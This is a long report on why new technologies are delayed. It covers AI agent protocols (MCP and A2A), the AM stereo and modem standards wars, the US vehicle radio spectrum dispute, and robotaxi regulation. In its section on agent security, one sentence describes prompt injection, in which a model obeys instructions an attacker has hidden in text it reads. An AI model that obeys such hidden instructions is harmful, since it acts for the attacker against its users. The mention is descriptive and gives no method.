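A language model produces text, so it needs a connection to other software to look up a customer's order or book a room. Without a shared protocol, meaning an agreed set of rules for exchanging messages, developers have to write each connection separately. Linking each of ten AI applications to each of fifty tools would take 500 connections. If they all follow the same protocol, developers need to write only 60 pieces of software, one for each application and tool.

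The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, does this for tools. The owner of a tool runs a program called a server, which lists the actions the tool can perform and the information each one requires. The AI application fetches this list and gives it to the model. When the model outputs a request for an action, the application sends it to the server, which carries out the action. The application then returns the result to the model.

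Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A shop's purchasing agent could read a supplier's card and get a quote for 500 chairs, even if different companies built the two agents with different models.

MCP's main potential rivals adopted it quickly. According to TinyFish, a publication on AI agents, OpenAI adopted it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April, and by December developers had published 10,000 MCP servers. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. THE Journal's *Linux Foundation Adopts Protocol for AI Agent Interoperability* (2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP among A2A's backers.

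IBM's Agent Communication Protocol was the most direct competitor to A2A until IBM merged it into A2A in August 2025. That December the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP among its first projects. A2A joined the foundation on 17 August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250.

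Governments got involved after the companies had largely converged on protocols. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-written protocols and research on agent security and identity. Companies can sell agents before that work is finished, but makers of some products need technical standards to show that they comply with laws such as the EU AI Act.

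MCP and A2A were not in a standards war by late 2026. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* points out that the two protocols do different jobs. They compete in some cases, since a developer can offer an agent through MCP as if it were a tool, but supporting both takes little work. The one clear contest, between Google's A2A and IBM's protocol, ended four months after A2A launched.

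The dispute also seems to have delayed very little. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, already uses A2A to pass tasks to agents inside other apps, and that people can start WeChat messages and calls through an assistant in the same way. Before A2A, engineers in finance and supply chains had to write a new connection for every pair of agents, which made such systems more expensive but didn't prevent them. A cautious company that waited for the first stable version would have waited eleven months, until March 2026, but writing and testing a specification takes time even without a dispute.

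The evidence for widespread use is weaker than the evidence for agreement. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts supporters, and a company can support a protocol without using it much. The MCP figure of 97 million downloads a month includes repeated downloads, many of them by automated systems. The foundations that publish these numbers also promote the protocols.

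Agents can be unsafe to connect even when they share a message format. In April 2025 security researchers found several weaknesses in MCP, including prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in text it reads. The stable version of A2A added cryptographic signatures to agent cards so that an agent can check whose card it is reading, but a company still has to decide whether to let the other agent spend the company's money. That decision is more likely than the choice of protocol to delay deployment.

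### Why one war lasted eleven years and another lasted one

Many owners of X2 and K56flex modems could convert them to V.90 by installing new software, so buying one during the standards war was a modest risk. An AM station that changed systems had to replace or adjust its equipment. One station objected that any standard other than Kahn's would force it to re-engineer its antennas. Listeners could not update the decoder chips built into their car radios. Agent protocols are entirely software, and one program can support several. Radio links between cars resemble AM stereo more closely, because the equipment stays in a vehicle for years.

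*Waging a Standards War* classes the modem contest as a truce, and *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) helps explain why a truce was possible. Divided standards do the most harm when network effects are strong, users want similar things, and money already spent makes it hard to switch, use both standards or build a converter.

**Converters.** A radio that could decode every system would have made the AM stereo dispute harmless to listeners. In 1980 Kahn claimed that decoding every system would add only 4 to 6 percent to the cost of a receiver, while Sony and Matsushita told the FCC that decoding all five was impractical. By 1987 only Motorola and Kahn were still competing. *Performance of Single and Multiple System AM Stereo Decoder Receivers* (Adams, Haakinson and colleagues, 1987) reports tests done for the US Commerce Department under strong and weak signals, with and without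 interference. A chip that decoded both systems performed about as well as the best chip that decoded only one.

The converter worked, but it did not end the standards war. Most AM listening took place in cars, and American carmakers were fitting radios that decoded only Motorola's system. The tests did not cover production costs, which experts had warned might be too high. Carmakers also had little to gain from supporting the few stations using Kahn's system. A converter shortens a standards war only if the people who choose the equipment have a reason to install it.

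A neutral body that the rivals accept can help settle a standards war. The modem companies could take their dispute to such a body, the ITU. The FCC was the obvious choice to settle the AM stereo dispute, but it withdrew its first decision and then refused to make another for eleven years. Neutral bodies can also fail because a technology's owner will not give up control of it. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* recounts how Sun Microsystems submitted its Java programming language to two standards organisations and withdrew it both times, once after a misunderstanding over who would maintain it and once over intellectual property.

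Anthropic and Google gave their protocols away, probably because they earn their money elsewhere. A protocol that connects more tools makes an AI model more useful to customers, whoever controls the protocol. Kahn and Motorola, by contrast, were competing over whose patented system would become the standard. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the bonus for winning was much larger in AM stereo, so each side had more reason to hold out.

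FM already offered stereo on radios that people owned, so each year of fighting over AM stereo made it less valuable and gave stations less reason to invest in either system. By the time the FCC chose a standard, winning was worth little. Modem makers faced a milder version of the same threat because cable and telephone companies were preparing much faster internet connections. A long standards war would have used up the few years modem makers had to sell 56K modems.

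The alternative to a common standard for AI agents is custom software for each connection. AI systems that write code are making that software cheaper, which makes the lack of a standard less of a problem and weakens the pressure to agree on one.

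## Radio links between cars, 1999 to 2026

In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 MHz of spectrum so that cars could warn each other of crashes by radio. The licences for the original system end on 14 December 2026. Only one carmaker, General Motors, sold American cars that used the system, and it built about 25,000 of them. The radios faced a rival design, as AM stereo did, and a dispute over spectrum, as cellular telephones did. They also depended on two federal agencies that disagreed about what the spectrum was for.

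### Why the first radio is worth so little

A car with the system repeatedly broadcasts a "basic safety message" containing its position, speed, heading and brake status. Nearby cars use the message to work out whether a collision is about to happen and, if so, warn their drivers. If a car brakes hard in front of a truck, the truck hides it from the driver behind and from that driver's camera and radar, but the radio signal gets through.

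The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes safety rules for cars, set out the advantages of radio links between cars in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017). It put their range at 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some sensors then in use. The signal is not affected by dirt or bright sunlight, and it is especially useful at intersections, where a driver turning left may not see an approaching car.

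A warning requires a radio in both cars. If a share *p* of cars have radios and cars meet at random, both have them in a share *p*² of meetings. The system therefore works in 1 percent of meetings when 10 percent of cars have radios, in a quarter at 50 percent, and in about four-fifths at 90 percent. The first buyer gets no benefit, so this is the adoption game from the start of the report with millions of players. NHTSA thought that without a legal requirement a critical mass "would take many years to develop, if ever".

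The average car on American roads was almost 12 years old in 2019, which suggests that owners replace perhaps 4 to 6 percent of cars a year. At that rate, even if every new car were required to have a radio, it would take 15 to 22 years for 90 percent of cars to have one. The Transportation Department considers that share, along with radios at 80 percent of traffic signals, necessary for the full benefit.

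Roadside radios become useful sooner than radio links between cars. *Connected Vehicles* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes buses in Utah that send traffic signals a request for a longer green light when they are running late. Schedule reliability rose from 88 to 94 percent. A public agency can put radios in both the buses and the signals, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt them. That is probably why agencies in 38 states held licences by 2022, while almost no private cars had the equipment.

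### From reserved spectrum to a proposed mandate

The FCC reserved the spectrum before anyone had settled the technical details. It gave the Transportation Department and the industry time to write them, and largely adopted their proposals in 2003. The new users still had to reach an agreement with the satellite companies already operating in the band, which took until 2008, and large road tests came after that. AT&T had developed its cellular network while the FCC was still deliberating, but much of the testing of car radios waited for the rules and the satellite agreement, and that wait may have delayed the technology by several years.

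The system used a relative of Wi-Fi called dedicated short-range communications (DSRC). In 2011 and 2012 researchers from several carmakers and the Transportation Department let about 100 drivers try it at each of six sites, and about 90 percent said they would be willing to have it in their own cars. That is weak evidence of demand, because the drivers were not paying for it. A more informative trial ran in Ann Arbor, Michigan, from 2012 to 2014, with radios in 2,800 cars, trucks and buses and at 24 roadside sites. The department and its partners said the warnings prevented or reduced potential crashes.

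The end of that trial in 2014 is a reasonable date for when the technology was ready. That August, NHTSA gave notice that it was considering a mandate. In September, General Motors announced that it would fit DSRC to some 2017 Cadillacs, so it needed about three years to get from a decision to a product.

NHTSA published its formal proposal on 12 January 2017. It would require all new cars, vans, sport utility vehicles and light pickup trucks to send and receive safety messages, and the agency expected carmakers to phase in the radios from 2021 to 2023. The agency estimated that just two kinds of warning would eventually prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than 1,000 deaths a year.

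The Transportation Department has also said that connected-vehicle technology could help avert about 80 percent of crashes in which the driver is not impaired. That figure is much less useful to a forecaster because it presumably covers every crash of a type that some warning might address, whether or not the driver would react in time. *The Need for Speed*, Chace's (2026) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites an official estimate of 36,640 road deaths in 2025, so 1,000 deaths would be a little under 3 percent of the total.

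### A rival radio and a smaller band

In 2013 the FCC asked for comments on letting Wi-Fi devices share the band. It planned three phases of joint testing with other agencies to find out whether sharing would cause interference, but the agencies completed only one. The Transportation Department later blamed the 2013 request for much of the industry's reluctance to install radios.

A second radio system, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), appeared in 2017, the year of the proposed mandate. It builds on mobile phone standards, but cars can use it to exchange messages directly, without a cell tower. Cars with C-V2X cannot communicate with cars that use DSRC. NHTSA's proposal permitted other technologies only if they could communicate with DSRC, so it effectively excluded C-V2X.

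Carmakers then began to pull back. Toyota suspended its DSRC plans in April 2019, citing possible interference from Wi-Fi and the possible loss of spectrum. General Motors (GM) stopped making its DSRC-equipped Cadillacs the same year and gave GAO a similar reason. Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* attributes the fall in deployments to the Cadillac CTS going out of production. Both explanations can be true, since GM could have put the radio in another model.

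In 2020 the industry's main association offered to install 5 million radios by 2025 if the FCC left all 75 MHz alone. The FCC refused. That November it opened the lower 45 MHz to unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi routers, kept the upper 30 MHz for vehicles, and required the vehicles to use C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) lists its main reasons:

- After 20 years, the DSRC services that were supposed to fill the band had not materialised.
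- Other technologies or other frequencies could provide the safety features, and in some cases already did.
- The extra 45 MHz would give Wi-Fi wider and faster channels.

The Transportation Department objected that 30 MHz was too little, that nobody had adequately tested C-V2X, and that Wi-Fi signals in neighboring frequencies could make the remaining channels unusable. Transport groups sued, and in August 2022 a federal appeals court ruled for the FCC.

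For more than two years after the decision, carmakers had no sensible radio to install, because DSRC was being phased out and the FCC did not grant the waiver that allowed C-V2X deployment until April 2023. The FCC's final technical rules for C-V2X took effect in February 2025. Government research also had to return to an earlier phase. Transportation Department officials told GAO that work on DSRC had reached the last of five phases by November 2020, while work on C-V2X was in the second phase nearly two years later.

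NHTSA withdrew its proposed mandate on 20 November 2023. In the withdrawal notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), it cited the new protocol and the FCC's changes to the band, and said it would need significant further analysis before deciding whether any standard was appropriate. A month earlier, its parent agency, the Department of Transportation, had released a draft plan for deploying the technology nationwide, which the National Transportation Safety Board reviewed in *V2X Deployment Plan* (2024).

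The FCC's 2024 rules require C-V2X but do not specify which version. Autotalks, a maker of vehicle radio chips, told the FCC that the three most relevant releases of the standard are not interoperable. The FCC replied that a fixed standard could hold back later improvements, and that it expected the industry to make all the equipment work together. It had been similarly confident in 1982, when it left the choice of an AM stereo standard to the market, although in 2024 it did rule out one of the two families of design.

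### Where deployment stood in late 2026

DSRC users have until 14 December 2026 to convert to C-V2X or switch off. The 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), the trade body for C-V2X, notes in *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025) that C-V2X equipment approved under the earlier waivers can stay in use. Agencies that bought DSRC need new equipment to convert. Caltrans (2025), California's transport department, reported that a research testbed needed new hardware, which was difficult to connect to the existing traffic controllers.

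The Transportation Department published the final version of its plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, in August 2024. It described the technology as "ready to deploy now" and, as Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* reports, aimed for nationwide deployment by 2036. The department's earlier roadmap, for DSRC, had aimed for 2040. The 2024 plan sets goals for states, cities and carmakers, but they are not legally binding. A consultant quoted in the same article doubted that carmakers would take part.

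There is some progress at the roadside:

- Arizona, Texas and Wyoming shared nearly $60 million in federal grants, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.
- Georgia had connected-vehicle equipment at more than 1,200 intersections and another 700 sites ready for C-V2X when METRO Magazine reported on its programme.
- Atlanta became home to the first US "Day One Deployment District" in 2025, according to 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).
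- Delaware completed successful demonstrations, and Chace told the Senate in June 2026 that the state was ready to expand them if it could find the money.

These reports come mostly from organisations that want more of the technology, and they count sites and grants. The safety estimate depends on how many cars can receive the messages, which the reports do not show. The *Microwave Journal* article, written before the FCC finished its rules, forecast that only 16 percent of vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have the radios. At that rate, only a tiny share of all cars on the road would have them in the early 2030s.

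Safety ratings, the star scores that testing bodies award to new cars, may give carmakers a stronger reason to install these radios. 5GAA reports that China's programme is exploring C-V2X warnings for 2027 and that Europe's is considering vehicle radio for 2029, though it says some of the tests need more work. In 2022, NHTSA proposed an upgrade to the American ratings that left the technology out. Selling one radio in many countries should also become cheaper. Telecompaper's *Qualcomm to add Japanese V2X frequency to Snapdragon auto chips* reports that the United States, the European Union, China and India are converging on the same band.

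### Which cause did the most damage

Carmakers blamed the FCC for creating uncertainty about the spectrum, and the FCC justified taking it by pointing out that carmakers had not used it. Other countries provide a rough test of the two explanations. The figures below come from GAO.

| Place | System | Cars with radios | Roadside units |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DSRC | About 25,000, built 2017–2019 | Licences in 38 states |
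| European Union | DSRC | Over 2 million by 2022 | About 2,300 |
| Japan | DSRC | About 240,000 in 2021 | Nearly 60,000 |
| China | C-V2X | Sales under way by 2022 | Nearly 7,000 |

Neither Europe nor Japan gave more than half of its band to Wi-Fi, yet both had radios in well under 1 percent of their cars. Almost all of Europe's total comes from Volkswagen's decision to fit them to the Golf. Safe spectrum therefore helps, since a carmaker that trusts it may install radios before its competitors do, but it doesn't get a country near 90 percent. China, which planned to put C-V2X in half of its new vehicles by 2025, relied on state direction to solve the same problem.

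The lack of a mandate looks like the most important cause. General Motors announced its Cadillac radios within weeks of NHTSA's 2014 notice, although the FCC's question about Wi-Fi had already been open for a year. The company apparently gave more weight to the likely mandate than to the uncertainty over spectrum.

NHTSA's stated reasons for withdrawing the mandate explain only part of why it failed. The agency published the proposal eight days before a change of president, and could have issued a final rule in the nearly four years before the FCC divided the band. Most organisations that commented supported a mandate, while many individuals worried about privacy, hacking or the health effects of radio waves. Automotive groups also told NHTSA that it would have to revisit the proposal if the FCC changed the band, which gave NHTSA a reason to wait for the FCC's decision.

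The FCC's decision made recovery much harder. It removed the system that NHTSA had based its tests and estimates on, and it gave opponents of a new mandate the good argument that nobody could yet show how well C-V2X would perform.

The second standard would have made the radios less useful even without the FCC. The carmakers' 2020 offer did not commit them to either system, because they wanted the industry to choose later. Five million cars is about 2 percent of those on American roads, so both cars would have had radios in about one encounter in 2,500. If half of the equipped cars had used each system, only half of those encounters would have produced a warning.

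That arithmetic also limits how much blame carmakers deserve. A company that fitted radios alone would have paid for a feature its customers could hardly ever use. Still, carmakers asked to keep spectrum they had barely used, and made the offer only when they were about to lose it. With cellular telephones, the rules held back a service that AT&T was eager to sell, whereas carmakers were free to sell DSRC for years and mostly chose not to, because no rule made their competitors do the same.

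The radios were ready in 2014, so ordinary carmakers could have been selling them by 2017 if they had needed three years, as General Motors did. By that estimate, the institutional delay had reached about nine years by late 2026. The rollout was also three years behind NHTSA's own schedule, which had every new car equipped by 2023. Both delays were still growing.

### What was lost

If NHTSA's schedule had held, roughly five years' worth of new cars would have had radios by the end of 2026, or 20 to 30 percent of cars on the road. Both cars would have had one in 4 to 9 percent of encounters between two cars. Scaling down from 1,000 deaths prevented a year with radios in 90 percent of cars gives about 50 to 110 deaths prevented a year, and perhaps a few hundred in total since 2021.

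Starting the same rollout a year later pushes every later stage back by a year, so each year of delay eventually removes about one year of the full benefit. By NHTSA's estimate, that is more than 1,000 additional deaths, most of them around 2040 or later. A five-year delay would lead to over 5,000 additional deaths if nothing else changed in the meantime.

Meanwhile, cameras and radar have improved. Many cars now use them to brake or steer back into their lane when the driver fails to react, and these systems work even if no other car has them. The better they get, the fewer crashes remain for radio to prevent, and self-driving cars could reduce the number further. NHTSA argued in 2017 that radio and sensors would remain complementary because sensors cannot detect a car around a corner. They still cannot detect one approaching from behind a building, but this limitation accounts for fewer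 crashes than the original case for the spectrum covered.

Some warnings now reach drivers without the reserved band. Chace describes alerts about nearby ambulances and road works that travel over ordinary mobile networks to navigation apps such as Waze. She heads ITS America, the trade group that sued the FCC over the band, and she now counts these alerts as vehicle-to-everything technology. They avoid the adoption problem because hundreds of millions of drivers already have the apps, but they are less suited to warning of an emergency stop two cars ahead, where a message has to arrive almost instantly.

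The smaller band may also have ruled out some of the most valuable uses. In 2021 a working group at ITS America concluded that 30 MHz would probably leave no room for left-turn warnings, messages that protect pedestrians, or coordination between automated vehicles, though warnings about sudden braking and approaching emergency vehicles would still fit. The group had an interest in making the loss look large, and the FCC maintained that more efficient equipment could provide the same safety in 30 MHz as in 75.

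These losses have to be weighed against the value of the Wi-Fi, which the FCC estimated at about $17 billion over 2023 to 2025, or nearly $6 billion a year. The Transportation Department countered that connected vehicles would bring more than $800 billion in future benefits, but the FCC rejected part of that sum because it included crash costs not specifically connected to the change in the band. GAO did not assess either calculation.

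US agencies usually value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million, so preventing 1,000 deaths a year would be worth over $10 billion, before counting injuries and damaged cars. On this rough comparison, the safety benefit would exceed the FCC's estimate for Wi-Fi, but it would arrive in full only around 2040 and only with a mandate, and the FCC still left vehicles 30 MHz. The Wi-Fi estimate also has weaknesses. Seven months before its decision, the FCC had opened up to 1,200 MHz of nearby spectrum to unlicensed devices, so another 45 MHz may have added less than it supposed. The FCC also restricted the new Wi-Fi use to indoor locations.

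If no mandate for the radios was coming, the FCC had a reasonable case for giving idle spectrum to people who would use it, but with a mandate, the safety benefits of keeping the spectrum for cars would probably have been larger in the long run. The two agencies disagreed about whether enough cars would ever have the radios, and each could make its own forecast come true.

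## Robotaxis: how much of the delay came from the rules

A robotaxi is a taxi that operates without a driver. Around 2016, several companies said robotaxis would be common by 2020 or 2021. By October 2026, the largest operator, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 of them in 15 American metropolitan areas. It was still not allowed to carry passengers without a driver in New York, Boston or Chicago.

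Unlike a car radio, a robotaxi is useful to its first passenger even if nobody else uses one, so little of this delay came from firms waiting for each other. Most of it came from engineering problems and the need for regulatory approval. These two causes are easier to separate here than in the earlier cases, because some states permitted driverless cars years before any company could run a service with them.

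### What the companies forecast

| Who and when | Forecast | Position at the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals, in large numbers, in a ride service by 2021 | No driverless service |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | A few self-driving rides, with a person at the wheel |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Large-scale service in dense cities in 2019 | No service until 2022 |
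| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Fewer than 1,000 cars at the end of 2022 |

Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a Semafor report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo would then reach the number in the Jaguar announcement about five years after the date the announcement implied.

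Some people in the industry were more careful. Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving project, told an audience in March 2016 that the technology might be three years away in some places and thirty in others, because it would start where the roads and weather were easy. His forecast has held up better than any in the table, none of which varied by place.

In May 2017, the think tank RethinkX forecast that fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which it assumed would come in about 2021. Arizona had given that approval by 2018. Eight years later, Waymo had a little over 500 cars in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg estimates listed in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). The Phoenix area has about five million people, so a lack of approval was not the main thing holding robotaxis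 back there.

### Arizona and Texas gave permission first

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies in August 2015 to support the testing of self-driving cars. Waymo began driving in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler with nobody at the wheel in late 2017. In January 2018 the state gave Waymo a permit to run a ride-hailing business, and in March Ducey issued an order that explicitly covered cars without drivers.

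Waymo started charging for rides in December 2018, but kept an employee behind the wheel. It did not open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, 31 months after Ducey's second order, and then only in about 50 square miles of suburbs. The pandemic accounts for some months of that gap, since Waymo stopped carrying passengers in March 2020, but the rest was due to the company's own judgement that its cars were not ready.

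Texas passed a law in 2017 that let companies run driverless cars without a special permit, but no company carried the public in one until Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, began in Austin at the end of 2022. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, tested in Austin and Miami, where state law allowed driverless cars. It still closed in October 2022, and Ford's management said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off. Ford therefore missed its 2021 date even where the rules did not block it.

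Other countries provide a further check, as they did for cellular telephones. In August 2022, the Chinese technology company Baidu received its first permits to charge for rides with no human driver in the car, in Wuhan and Chongqing. If robotaxis had been ready in 2017, China's government was keen enough on them that a paid driverless service would probably have been running there before August 2022.

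### California's two agencies

In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a person at the wheel, and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them.

The department's rules for driverless testing took effect in April 2018, and Waymo got the first permit that October. The commission opened a route to paid driverless rides in November 2020. Cruise got the first permit for these rides in June 2022, but it covered only part of San Francisco and only at night. In both cases the permit route existed before any company was ready to use it widely.

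For a while, permission then lagged behind the technology. By late 2022, Waymo was carrying the public in San Francisco without a driver but could not charge fares, and it applied for permission to do so that December. City officials objected that stalled robotaxis had blocked fire engines and buses. The commission postponed its vote twice before approving both companies for paid service at all hours on 10 August 2023.

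The commission took about eight months, which is a fair estimate of the institutional delay in San Francisco. Waymo then kept a waiting list until June 2024, so its own pace added more time than the commission did.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise's approval lasted less than eleven weeks. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

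The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm also found that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and did not mention it, and it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with the federal government and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

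Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state, although only California had ordered it to. General Motors ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Little of this counts as institutional delay. A car that cannot detect a person underneath it is arguably not ready, and Cruise's dealings with officials made the consequences much worse. Waymo worked in the same city under the same two agencies, kept its permits, and got permission to expand into Los Angeles in March 2024.

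Arizona had responded similarly in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing but let Waymo continue. In both states, officials punished one company without restricting the technology itself. The California accident still reduced competition, because it removed Cruise, the only other company with a paid driverless service in the country.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

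Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported that in October it had 4,000 to 4,500 cars in 15 metropolitan areas and was preparing to enter another dozen cities.

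In June, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). California's numbers are firmer because operators have to report to the commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles were driven with no passenger, which raises the cost of each ride.

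Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Its cars in California therefore averaged at most about 24 rides a day each. At that rate, 20,000 cars would provide fewer than half of the million daily trips that Waymo mentioned in 2018.

About half of Waymo's fleet was in California, which has the most elaborate permit system of any state where the company operates. The four Texas cities, which had much lighter rules for most of the period, had around 500 cars in total. The comparison is loose because Waymo is a Californian company and San Francisco suits its business, but a slow permit process seems to have been much less of an obstacle than having no process.

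Rivals are far behind. Amazon's Zoox has been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025 in a car with no steering wheel, and says more than half a million people have ridden in it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2019 that the company would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

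### Cities that are still closed

New York law requires a human driver. Waymo began testing a handful of cars in Manhattan and Brooklyn in 2025 with employees at the wheel, but that permit has expired. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that no company may run a driverless service anywhere in the state. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, for which each company would pay $1 million. She withdrew the plan in February after labor unions objected. Two legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

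Popa concludes that the obstacle in New York City is political, not technical, and unlikely to be temporary. Politics is what stops Waymo there today, though nobody has shown that its cars could handle Manhattan without a driver. The obstacle could also last, since Hochul's plan left out New York City, and even a success for Waymo in the state capital might not have opened the market it most wants.

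Massachusetts followed a similar course. After a union representing more than 70,000 app drivers objected, Governor Maura Healey dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026). In August 2026, Waymo's cars were on Boston's streets with a person in the driver's seat. In November, a group led by a former state transportation secretary urged the state to build an oversight system before the cars become widespread (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts*, 2026).

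Other cities were still deciding in the autumn of 2026:

- **Chicago.** Waymo's employees had been driving its cars around the city since February to map it, while a bill for a pilot programme sat in a committee of the Illinois House, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*.
- **Washington, DC.** A revised bill would allow up to 200 cars per operator and give ride-hailing drivers the right to organize, as Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, describes.
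- **Minneapolis.** An ordinance requiring a human monitor in every robotaxi went to a final council vote on 1 October. The mayor had criticized it and could veto it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

Job losses are the main objection in most of these places. One union estimates that each robotaxi replaces about four human jobs. Arizona opened its roads in 2015, before robotaxis competed with taxi drivers, so drivers had little reason to organize against them. The opposition grew once the cars worked. A forecaster in 2018 who assumed that other states would follow Arizona would have missed that the technology's success would help create this obstacle.

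Safety is a harder issue for Waymo's supporters. The company says its cars injure pedestrians less often than human drivers do. But NHTSA, the federal car-safety agency, is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a California school, and Waymo has acknowledged that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin. Jefferson also cites a Johns Hopkins analysis that found the industry's safety data limited and inconsistent. A state that waits may therefore learn something useful, but waiting still delays deployment.

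States that have allowed robotaxis are adding rules without barring them again. California will penalize companies whose cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

### Cars without steering wheels

Federal law was no obstacle to Waymo, because its cars are ordinary models with extra sensors and computers. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting the federal safety standards, and a car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet them whether or not anyone uses the controls. But the standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a company that leaves out the controls needs an exemption from NHTSA. Each exemption covers at most 2,500 cars in any twelve months.

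General Motors asked for an exemption in January 2018 and withdrew the request in 2020 without a decision. Cruise applied for an exemption for a different vehicle, the Origin, in 2022 and still had no decision when General Motors stopped work on the vehicle in 2024, partly because of regulatory uncertainty. Neither wait delayed Cruise's service much, because the service used converted Chevrolets with steering wheels.

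At the end of July 2026, Zoox got the first exemption that lets a company charge for rides in a car with no steering wheel. By then it had been carrying the public for free in Las Vegas for more than ten months, and it still needs state and local approval. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) gives the limit as 2,500 cars a year, which matches the law, while ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives it as 2,500 over two years. Either limit is far below the 10,000 cars a year that Amazon hopes eventually to build, so the cap will limit Zoox if its factory gets anywhere near that figure.

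The House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2017 that would have raised the cap in stages to 100,000 cars a year, but the Senate never passed its own version. The old limit still applied to Zoox nine years later.

NHTSA has moved faster than Congress. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The federal government is also writing safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Neither change would allow robotaxis in New York, where the obstacle is a state law about drivers.

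### Phoenix and New York compared

Ford's date, the end of 2021, reasonably represents the forecasts of the time. If the small suburban service of October 2020 counts, Phoenix had robotaxis before then. But the companies had promised something closer to a service covering much of the metropolitan area, which Waymo reached in May 2023 when it joined its downtown and suburban zones into one of about 180 square miles.

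The delay in New York is harder to estimate because we have to guess when Waymo could have opened there under a law like Arizona's. One possible guide is Denver, where Waymo announced its plans in September 2025 and opened to the public a year later. Waymo got its New York test permit in August 2025, so at Denver's pace it would have opened in New York in about August 2026. By that estimate, the law has so far delayed Waymo by only a few months.

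But Waymo might have started much earlier in a city that welcomed it. If it would have opened to everyone in New York in June 2024, as it did in San Francisco, the law has delayed it by about two and a half years. But its cars may not yet be able to handle Manhattan's traffic and a New York winter, in which case the law has caused no delay. About one year is a sensible middle estimate.

| | Phoenix | New York |
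|---|---|---|
| Driverless service permitted | March 2018 | Not yet |
| Wide public service | May 2023 | Not yet |
| Slip from the end of 2021 | About 1.4 years | About 5 years so far |
| Institutional delay | None | About 1 year (0 to 2.5) |
| Technology and rollout | About 1.4 years | About 4 years (2.5 to 5) |

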